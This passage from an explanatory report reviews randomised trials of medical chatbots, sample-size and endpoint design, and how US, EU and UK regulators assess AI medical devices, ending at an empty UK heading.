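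Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall, which seems right because it is unclear whether they were healthier. The closest measure to a health outcome was whether patients returned to the same hospital within two weeks. Patients with access did so 1.2 percentage points less often. This difference was only marginally significant, and it was not significant when the researchers counted only first visits or allowed for patients sharing a doctor. Patients who didn't return may have recovered, gone elsewhere or given up. Prescribing fewer antibiotics may be an improvement in a country where doctors overprescribe them, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

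In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of patients with access said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of the others. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and fewer of those with access did. According to hospital records, patients with access bought their medicines and completed their tests about as often as the others, so the difference in intentions may not have mattered much in practice.

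The researchers also included 62 doctors whose patients never received the link. Meeting patients who had used the chatbot could have changed how the participating doctors treated their other patients, in which case comparing patients of the same doctor would have understated the effect. The researchers found no sign of this.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

The 4.6-point fall in prescriptions is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it, including the 83% of visits before which nobody used it. Comparing users with non-users directly would be misleading, because users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. If the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it, the whole effect must have come from the users:

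Effect per user = effect of the offer / share who used it = 4.6 / 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

By the same division, using the chatbot raised testing by about 16 points. A hospital deciding whether to send out links needs the effect of the offer, because it can expect many patients to ignore them. Someone deciding whether to use the chatbot would want the effect per user, but that figure applies only to the sort of people who used it in the trial. It also adds no evidence, because the division increases the estimate and the width of its confidence interval by the same factor.

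A fall of 27 points is large for conversations that averaged little more than one message and one reply. The hospital also sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use the tool. If that message led some patients who never opened the link to prepare in other ways, such as by consulting a different chatbot, the estimated effect per user would be too high. The 4.6 points would still be a valid estimate of the offer's effect.

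### Other trials with patients

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment and sends the doctor a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Among 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals, consultations lasted an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes when they had not. Patients who had used it found communication easier, and doctors rated its reports as much more helpful than those for the control group. The comparison of reports favoured PreA, because the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

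Consultations were 29% shorter, but the trial did not measure health, and a shorter consultation benefits patients only if the doctor still learns what matters. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) proposes a better endpoint for such tools: the share of patients whose main symptoms or concerns are missing or wrong after the chatbot's intake. Researchers would first ask patients in both groups the same neutral question about what they wanted to discuss.

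Another Chinese trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), randomised 2,113 people, but both groups used the chatbot. Only one group first watched short lessons on how to use it, and that group scored higher on awareness of health needs. This result supports the lessons but doesn't show whether the chatbot is better than usual care. The researchers could not arrange a usual-care group because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

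A US trial came closer to what is needed. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities to a maternal health chatbot or to monthly children's books, and followed them for 12 months. Average anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96) and depression scores by −0.23 points (−1.05 to 0.59). These intervals rule out an average improvement of much more than one point, on scales that run to 21 for anxiety and 27 for depression. The researchers also found no significant difference in emergency visits, but 400 people are too few to conclude much about these.

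The chatbot could still have helped women who were already unwell without this showing in the average. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports that about one in eight women has depressive symptoms around the time of birth. If the participants were typical, only about 50 of the 400 had symptoms that a chatbot could relieve. Within the chatbot group, heavier users were more anxious, but anxious people may have used it more.

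Chatbots that deliver psychological treatment have better results. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waiting list did. A waiting list, which was also the comparator for Tessa, is easy to outperform because people on it get no attention and know they are not getting the treatment. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a protocol for a review, similarly warns about trials that compare a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material.

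A trial among university students used a tougher comparator, face-to-face group therapy. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores after 12 weeks than those in group therapy. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that the investigators still see such tools mainly as an addition to care or an early intervention. These trials show that researchers can measure a chatbot's effect on patients' health, at least when many participants have symptoms and a questionnaire can track them. But weeks of therapy for a known problem differ greatly from one answer about new chest pain. No published trial appears to have randomised people with new physical symptoms to a public chatbot and then counted missed emergencies, admissions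 or deaths.

### How many patients a trial needs

Serious outcomes are rare, which is the main reason such trials are scarce. For an outcome that occurs in a share *p₁* of the control group and *p₂* of the group with the tool, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial needs about 10,800 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005², where the factor 7.85 follows from the 80% chance and the 5% level.

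A trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, the same correction as for repeated answers to the same vignette, where m is now the number of patients per clinician. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a correction of 1.5, which would raise the requirement to about 16,200 patients per group, or 32,400 in all, more than three times as many as they enrolled. They report an estimate of more than 100,000 patients for a trial measuring deaths and hospital admissions.

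Low take-up increases the required sample size far more. If only 17% of people offered a chatbot use it, a benefit of 0.5 percentage points among users shrinks to 0.085 points across everyone offered it. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so it rises by a factor of about 35 (1/0.17²).

| Failure rate without the tool | Failure rate among users | Share who use it | Patients per group, before clustering |
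|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 100% | 10,800 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 50% | 43,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 17% | 375,000 |
| 20% | 15% | 100% | 900 |

The figures for partial take-up use the simple factor, and the full formula gives slightly higher ones. Take-up as low as 17% is not unusual. In *Examining Impacts of an AI-based Nutrition Education Chatbot*, Ranjit, Sharma and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to pregnant Medicaid patients in Texas and concluded that it had minimal effect on how much fruit and vegetables they ate because uptake was poor. In Google's visit-preparation trial, run by Tan and colleagues, only 28% of the people offered the tool started a conversation.

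Researchers can avoid most of this loss by randomising people at the moment they ask a question. Half would get the chatbot's answer and half would get a nurse line or a page of search results, so nearly everyone would receive what the trial assigned them. But people in the control group could still open ChatGPT on their phones. If 30% of them did, and ChatGPT worked as well as the chatbot under test, the difference between the groups would shrink by 30% and the trial would need twice as many people.

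Enrolling people at higher risk also helps, as the last row of the table shows. Bad outcomes are common enough among patients recently discharged with heart failure, for example, that a trial with about 1,000 people per group could be informative. But the result would not apply to healthy 30-year-olds with a cough.

A hospital could not run a trial with 750,000 participants, but OpenAI might be able to, since hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health each week. The company could randomly assign consenting users to see one of two versions of an answer. It would be harder to learn what happened to them afterwards. Some users in the United States have connected their medical records to ChatGPT, which could make it possible to follow them up, but they probably differ from people who have no doctor.

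### The choice of outcome and the length of follow-up

An endpoint is the outcome by which researchers judge a trial. Death and hospital admission matter most and are hard to dispute, but they are rare in primary care. Combining several outcomes into a composite endpoint produces more events, as in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, but it can mix serious events with minor ones. Their composite counted both death and a return visit for the same cough as treatment failures. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which are errors in the process of care that may or may not harm the patient. A trial with a composite endpoint should report each component separately.

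Agweyu and colleagues say that the right primary outcome for a general-purpose tool is still an open question, because no single disease covers what it does. A chatbot's intended use narrows the choice. A trial of emergency triage could measure the time from first message to treatment among people who turn out to have an emergency, and needless visits among the rest. For advice on managing blood pressure, measuring blood pressure would be enough, because good evidence links it to strokes. For a tool that only explains things, whether patients feel informed is a reasonable endpoint.

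Researchers also have to calculate the sample size for the outcome they care about. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, 2026) tested a chatbot in a pilot trial with 45 South Korean dialysis patients. A version that used each patient's clinical data reduced unmet information needs more than a general version did, but not significantly more than standard care. Hwang proposes a trial of long-term clinical outcomes with 50 to 55 patients per group. That might be enough to detect a change in the questionnaire score for unmet needs. It would be enough to detect a change in hospital admissions only if the effect were very large, such as a fall in the share of patients admitted from 50% to 25%.

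Follow-up should last as long as the likely harm takes to appear. Fourteen days is long enough to detect most heart attacks and severe infections that a tool has missed, but not a delayed cancer diagnosis or the effects of untreated high blood pressure. Longer follow-up can also show whether a change lasts. Chen and colleagues checked hospital records three to six months later. The fall in prescribing had disappeared, but testing was still 1.6 points higher among patients offered the chatbot, a marginally significant difference.

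### Showing that a chatbot is no worse

A chatbot that is cheaper or easier to reach than a nurse line may be worth having even if it is no better. Researchers can use a non-inferiority trial to test whether it is close enough. They decide in advance how much worse the chatbot could be and still be acceptable, which is called the margin. The confidence interval for the difference between the two must then exclude anything worse than the margin. Suppose 2% of a nurse line's callers have a bad outcome and the margin is half a percentage point. If the chatbot is exactly as good as the nurses, the trial needs about 12,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the chatbot is within the margin.

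The Kenyan trial had no such margin. If the researchers had set one in advance at an odds ratio of 1.25, the tool would have met it for treatment failure, where the upper limit was 1.08, but not for death or hospital admission, where the upper limit was 1.94. Setting a margin now would be no use, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a margin that it satisfies.

Low take-up is especially dangerous in non-inferiority trials, because it makes the two groups' outcomes look more alike. If 17% of patients offered a chatbot used it, and it doubled their rate of bad outcomes from 2% to 4%, the rate in the whole group would rise to only 2.34%. In a large enough trial with a margin of half a percentage point, the chatbot could then be judged non-inferior. Non-inferiority trials should therefore require high take-up and report the effect of using the chatbot as well as the effect of being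 offered it.

### Reporting the trial

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, extends it to AI. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI report the version of the system, how it received its input, what happened when that input was poor, what the system produced, and how people used the output. They also report an analysis of the system's errors and give details of access to the system or its code.

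Agweyu and colleagues followed the checklist. They named the GPT-4o release and its settings, published the full instructions given to the model, and had experts grade 1,000 of its outputs. Chen and colleagues, who are economists, said only that their chatbot uses "a widely used general-purpose architecture", so a hospital that wanted to repeat their trial would not know which model to use.

The older parts of CONSORT matter just as much, especially the account of who dropped out. The main analysis in Kenya left out 306 patients seen by officers from both groups and 254 seen by several officers from the same group. A strict intention-to-treat analysis would have kept these patients and assigned them to a group by a fixed rule. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the control group. These 90 are a small share of the 9,691 patients, but the result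 depends on 196 treatment failures, so a difference of 32 in losses is worth reporting and testing.

### Whether trials can keep up with new models

Critics often object that trials take so long that nobody uses the tested models any more by the time the results are published. The maternal health trial began enrolling in October 2023, ended follow-up in December 2025 and was published in late 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept part of the objection, calling their results a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

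Much of the delay, though, comes from analysing the data and publishing the paper. The Kenyan team enrolled 9,691 people in 12 weeks. The journal received the paper five months later and accepted it almost six months after that. Researchers could have reported the result within a few months of the last phone call if they had prepared their analysis in advance and published a preprint.

Better models also would not remove every obstacle found in the trials. Most of AI Consult's red alerts were already sound, but officers often did not act on them, and many patients would have recovered anyway. Five in six visits in Sichuan went ahead without the chatbot. More people might use a more capable model and follow its advice, but this is uncertain.

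An adaptive trial can add each new version of a chatbot as a further group under one protocol, compare it with a shared control group, and drop versions that do badly. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way and showed in about three months that dexamethasone saves lives. Its results came quickly because about a quarter of its patients on usual care died within 28 days. But with a failure rate of 2%, each chatbot version would need its own 10,800 patients. At the Kenyan trial's pace of about 800 patients a week, one comparison would take about half a year even without clustering, and the developer might have replaced the version by then.

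Health services that have already decided to adopt a tool can use a stepped-wedge trial. Clinics switch the tool on in random order until all of them have it, and researchers compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting. Nobody goes without the tool for long. But clinics that start later use it in a different season, and perhaps with a newer model, so the analysis has to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time. The design does not work for a chatbot that anyone can already open, though a company could release a new health feature region by region in random order.

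Researchers can also test a class of tools instead of one version. Operators of AI Consult can replace its model without rebuilding the rest of the service, so a trial could evaluate the service while the model changes, with fixed rules for testing each update. The result would be an average across versions, which could hide a bad one.

Alternatively, researchers can check whether the finding is likely to carry over to other models. Chen and colleagues sent their patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When these models mentioned tests, they recommended them without reservation 92% to 99% of the time. For medicines, the range was 10% to 56%. Other chatbots would therefore probably push patients towards tests too, but some could have a much smaller effect on prescriptions.

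This reasoning resembles the argument of Lord, Irwig and Simes that old treatment trials can support a new diagnostic test if it finds the same patients as the old test. It works best when an update leaves the kind of advice, the users and the setting unchanged. It is much weaker when a new version asks more questions, reads medical records or sounds more confident, because people may then respond to it differently. Developers still have to re-test each update for new faults, whatever an earlier trial found.

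## What regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require

No regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires every health chatbot to pass a randomised trial before release. Some chatbots need no permission, because medical device law covers only products with a medical purpose, and whether a product has one depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

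### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. European and British law also start from the maker's intended purpose. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, explains that companies generally do not intend foundation models as devices. These are general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own products. A company that adapts one to diagnose rashes has made a device, even if other products use the same model to draft emails.

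OpenAI's statement that its health product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" matters legally because a chatbot that only provides general information may fall outside device law. But the FDA can also infer a maker's intent from advertising and from how the product is sold, so the disclaimer doesn't settle whether device law applies. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider what their software realistically tells users as well as what they claim for it. OpenAI promotes its product for comparing lab results and going through treatment options, which comes close to what device law covers.

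Because the FDA regulates software by its purpose, a company would need clearance to sell an app that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to add, but not to offer a general chatbot that may well answer the same question. The chatbot could be more dangerous because no clinician has set a maximum dose. There is a reasonable case for regulating by purpose, since otherwise the law might cover every search engine and medical textbook. That case is weaker when a company builds a dedicated health feature and invites people to connect their medical records.

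### Three questions about medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose members include the FDA and the European Commission, published a scheme in 2017 for evaluating software as a medical device. This term means software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a physical device. The scheme's three parts apply as follows to the invented triage chatbot described earlier.

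Valid clinical association means that the software's output has an established link to the patient's condition. For the chatbot, the developer would have to show that the symptoms it treats as urgent indicate emergencies. Published studies and guidelines can often supply this evidence.

Analytical validation tests whether the software reliably turns its input into the right output. If a user types that the pain started an hour ago and has spread to the left arm, the chatbot should record both facts and reach the same disposition each time.

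Clinical validation tests whether the output serves its intended purpose for the intended patients in the intended setting, which here means adults typing at home.

Despite its name, the third term doesn't require proof that patients benefit. A developer can often satisfy it with sensitivity and specificity, which are only level 2 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme. A chatbot could pass all three parts without anyone checking whether its users went to hospital or recovered. The three-part test is also better suited to a chatbot with four possible answers than to an open-ended one, which has no fixed list of outputs to validate.

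### The three US routes

The FDA puts devices in three classes by risk, from class I (low) to class III (high). A device that needs FDA authorisation usually takes one of three routes. The figures in the last column of the table come from *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a review of the 950 AI devices authorised by June 2024.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | AI devices |
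|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called the predicate, is already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence: the same intended use, and any new technology is as safe and effective and raises no different safety questions | 924 |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, with controls suited to the risk | 22 |
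| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies | 4 |

The 510(k) route resembles the argument of Lord, Irwig and Simes for accepting some new tests without a new trial, but they required good evidence that treating the patients helps. A 510(k) applicant must show equivalence to a predicate device, whose maker may never have shown that the device improved anyone's health.

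The maker of a public chatbot that diagnoses any complaint would struggle to find a predicate. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, suggests in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that open-ended diagnosis, and triage without fixed rules for escalation, might need the De Novo route. A device authorised through De Novo can itself serve as a predicate, so if the FDA accepted accuracy on written cases as sufficient evidence for the first such chatbot, later companies could ask for the same treatment.

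### Software for clinicians and software for patients

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient. In 2016 Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information such as records and guidelines, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on it.

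A tool like AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes, might qualify for the US exclusion if it explained its advice well enough. The same advice sent to a patient would not, because the exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals. Congress assumed that a trained person could catch a mistake, but *Faithful or Just Plausible?* suggests that patients often can't.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened two guidance documents. Its 2022 guidance on decision support had treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The second document covers low-risk wellness products, such as sleep and fitness trackers. It can now also include some wearables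 that estimate measures such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, if the maker does not claim that they detect or manage disease.

Neither change exempts software that diagnoses or triages patients. The wellness guidance may still matter for chatbots, because a company can offer a chatbot's comments on sleep and heart rate as wellness advice, and users can then ask it what an unusual reading means.

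### UpDoc, a conversational tool for insulin

UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments, is the closest thing so far to a US precedent for a patient-facing language model. In June 2026 its maker announced it as the first FDA-cleared software device to use language models with patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The FDA had issued clearance K253281 on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application.

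The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc, a much narrower product than a chatbot that gives medical advice. UpDoc is available only on prescription. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target, the rule for changing the dose, and the safety instructions for high and low blood sugar. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken by voice or text, and the software computes the next instruction from the clinician's plan. The FDA classed UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator.

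The predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also adjusts insulin within a clinician's instructions. The "Clinical Studies" section of the summary for UpDoc reads only "Not applicable". The FDA relied on software testing, a risk analysis, and studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or any error rates. It mentions a "Conversation Service" but not a language model. Innolitics therefore thought the June announcement might refer to a later clearance, while McGuireWoods links it to the December clearance.

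The company did have a clinical trial in its history. In 2023 Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford reported an eight-week randomised trial in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust long-acting insulin. Half used a voice assistant that applied their clinician's protocol, and the others had standard care. The median time to reach the best dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days with standard care. Blood sugar came under control in 13 of 16 patients with the assistant and 4 of 16 without it.

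That is a large effect on a measure closely tied to patients' health, but 16 users are far too few to establish safety. Even if none had a dangerous fall in blood sugar, the upper bound on the risk would be about 17%. The trial ended in 2022, more than a year before UpDoc publicly described a product that used language models. The trial supports the idea of delivering an insulin protocol through conversation, but doesn't show how safely a language model does it.

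The predicate's evidence applies better here than it would to most chatbots. The predicate had its own randomised trial of 181 patients, published in 2019, in which long-term blood sugar fell further with d-Nav than without it. The clinician's protocol still limits the dose, so the conversational model can't invent a treatment. The main new risk is that the model will pass on the wrong facts. If a patient says their glucose is "one fifteen" and the software records 150, a sound formula could recommend too much insulin. A developer can measure this risk without waiting for injuries, by comparing thousands of spoken reports with the recorded values.

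The FDA also approved six kinds of future change in advance, including new insulin products, more languages and new ways to enter data. All must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", so that the same data and plan always produce the same dose. The six do not explicitly include replacing the model that conducts the conversation.

UpDoc therefore offers little precedent for a chatbot that diagnoses patients or chooses their treatment on its own. It does show one way to make patient-facing advice easier to validate, which is to use the model for the conversation and an already tested rule for the medical decision.

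### How many authorised AI devices have outcome data

AI devices commonly reach the US market without a trial of their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve of the 34 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a main outcome that directly concerned patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. For 28 the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure, and for the other three it was a process measure.

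The paper's abstract calls all 34 trials prospective, but its breakdown classes four as retrospective. The count of three is based on what the trials set out to measure, so it doesn't show that any of the devices made patients healthier.

The search is a more serious weakness, because the researchers found registered trials by following links in the FDA's summaries and would miss any trial that a summary did not link to. None of the 34 trials took place solely in one country outside the United States, so Sweden's MASAI trial appears to be missing, although the FDA has cleared the mammography software it tested.

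Other reviews found more evidence by counting differently. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked 3 of 1,059 radiology devices to registered trials. The earlier review of 950 devices examined the FDA documents for 717 radiology devices and found that 33 had undergone prospective testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six randomised trials in the summaries of 691 devices. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is probably higher than three, but even 30 would be only about 2% of the total.

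Many of these devices may not need an outcome trial. More than three-quarters are for radiology, where evidence of accuracy can reasonably be enough for a program that outlines an organ on a scan. Abulibdeh and colleagues go too far when they treat every missing trial as a gap in validation. Their count is still a useful warning against taking "FDA-cleared" to mean that a product has made patients healthier.

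### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the agency says on its web page that the paper does not set out what evidence it expects in future applications or whether it has the legal authority to adopt these ideas. Formal policy may take a long time. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and key guidance only years later.

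The FDA proposes to judge risk on a grid that combines what the software does with how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), by regulatory specialist Adrienne Lenz, lists the four levels of what the software does: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone.

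Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples of how risk varies by use. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, as is advising on a change of insulin dose, even though the software only produces words in both cases. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection is lower-risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own for a stroke.

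Hall Render explains that a chatbot's advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less so. A conversation can begin with general information and drift into instructions, so the FDA would consider where conversations realistically lead. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output. The FDA would count both under-triage and over-triage as harmful.

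ChatGPT's reply to a user with chest pain would rank high on this grid regardless of any disclaimer. But the grid applies only to devices, and Covington points out that the paper doesn't help developers determine whether a function is a device. The most important question for public chatbots, whether they count as devices, is therefore still open.

#### Ten elements of benchmarking

The FDA compares its approach to evidence with how medicine trains and licenses clinicians. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test core skills and then watch the doctor practise. A device would similarly undergo benchmarking, followed by what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. The table is based on Innolitics' account of the ten benchmarking elements. A developer would choose among them according to the product's use and risk.

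| Element | Faults that the tests should reveal |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Escalating too late as a case gets worse, false reassurance, needless alarm |
| Staying within scope | Users or hidden instructions push the tool past its limits, or it refuses too much |
| Expressing uncertainty | Confident answers where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge | Advice that contradicts current guidelines or overlooks a drug interaction |
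| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, or settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses wrong for the patient's weight or kidneys, or mistakes with units |
| Communication | Language that is too difficult or coercive, or that encourages blind trust |
| Consistency | Different advice when a question is repeated or reworded |
| Performance across groups | Worse advice for people with some dialects, accents or levels of literacy |
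| Acting in several steps | Missing a failed step, or taking an irreversible one without a human check |

This list is much better than a single exam score. It covers faults that earlier studies found in real products, such as the unreliable crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. The FDA would also test the product as users will see it, rather than the foundation model alone. That makes sense given how much the surrounding software changed the results in *ALLMTS*.

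Developers would set the methods, scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The people who judge the answers should be independent of both the product's developer and the company that made the model. A language model could also judge the answers if it met the same condition, but the developer would first need to check its judgments against those of clinicians, because an independent model can still be inaccurate.

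#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not predict how a product performs in real care, so the FDA lists five ways to confirm the results. Innolitics describes them in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the product on past patients' real inputs.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on current cases with its output hidden.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors, as in Google's early tests of AMIE.
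4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge the product's output on real cases, with or without knowing its source.
5. A prospective study follows patients forward in time, and may randomise them.

The FDA does not suggest that every product needs a prospective study. That seems right for a tool that explains what ferritin is. But for triage by a public chatbot, none of the first four methods shows what untrained people leave out when they describe real symptoms, or what they do after reading the reply. Trained actors do not reveal these omissions, because they know which facts the script contains. A trial like the one in Oxford would fill part of this gap at little risk, and the FDA could usefully add it to the list.

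The FDA also suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard is easier to meet and perhaps more realistic, but it assumes that the user would otherwise have seen a clinician.

Covington mainly criticizes the FDA for not saying how much of this evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to classes I to III. A developer could place a triage chatbot in the high-risk corner and still not know whether shadow deployment would be enough. Lenz argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz would prefer the FDA to explain first how a company should specify the performance of a product whose answers vary, because the pass marks depend on that specification.

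#### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, submitted one of the most detailed, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports the grid as a guide to evidence but doesn't want it to become a new system of legal classes. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies could otherwise place the same product in different cells. It also prefers tests of specific tasks to general claims of "competency", which could suggest that a product has a doctor's broad abilities.

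Those are sensible requests. The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default is less convincing. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that changes a drug dose today, as the Chamber says, but the grid already accounts for that difference. When two tools give the same advice, the one a patient uses alone at home has fewer checks, so its developer should have to show that people can use it safely.

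Provider groups disagreed with technology companies about who should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that the groups want device makers to be responsible because they are best placed to evaluate their products. But a device's maker may know little about the foundation model inside it. The FDA proposes a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer could describe the model's training data, known failures and update plans. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this with a gel capsule manufacturer giving the FDA a confidential recipe that drug companies can rely on. The file would not clear the model for any medical use, and model developers may see little reason to submit one.

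The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an idea related to its TEMPO pilot for digital health devices.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exclusion for software that advises clinicians. A language model that helps doctors choose a treatment can therefore be regulated as a medical device in Germany but not in the United States. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature, obtained European certification as a class IIb device in 2025.

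The classes run from I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 of the regulation puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It goes in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Most other software is in class I.

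The hypothetical triage chatbot could easily be in class III, because telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home can kill them. A tool that advises only on hay fever might be in class IIa. Makers of ordinary class I software can declare compliance themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organisation approved by a national authority) must assess the maker's system and documents.

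Every maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, collecting and appraising the clinical evidence for the device's stated purpose. European guidance follows nearly the same three parts as the international scheme. For class III devices, the regulation normally requires a clinical investigation, which is a study in people that does not have to be randomised. There are exceptions, such as for some devices equivalent to ones already on the market.

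The regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health that is measurable and relevant to patients, but the definition also includes outcomes "related to diagnosis" and benefits to patient management. A company can therefore argue that a correct recommendation about what care to seek is itself the benefit. Whether accuracy is enough in practice depends largely on whether the notified body asks what users did with the advice.

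A symptom checker whose maker declared it class I before May 2021 can stay on the market until the end of 2028 under certain conditions, even if Rule 11 now puts it in a higher class. One condition is that its design and purpose do not change significantly, so a company that replaced its checker's decision tree with a language model would very probably lose this protection.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties for makers of high-risk systems. An AI device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so a chatbot in class IIa or above qualifies. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Makers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show suitable accuracy and robustness. None of these duties requires a trial of patient outcomes.

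The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to the separately listed systems from August 2026 and to products such as medical devices from August 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 of the device regulation so that more software would fall into lower classes. It also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies the high-risk duties directly.

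Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed separate duties on makers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, and makers of the most capable ones must also assess serious risks to society. A company can meet these duties without testing whether its chatbot recognises the symptoms of a stroke.

### The United Kingdom

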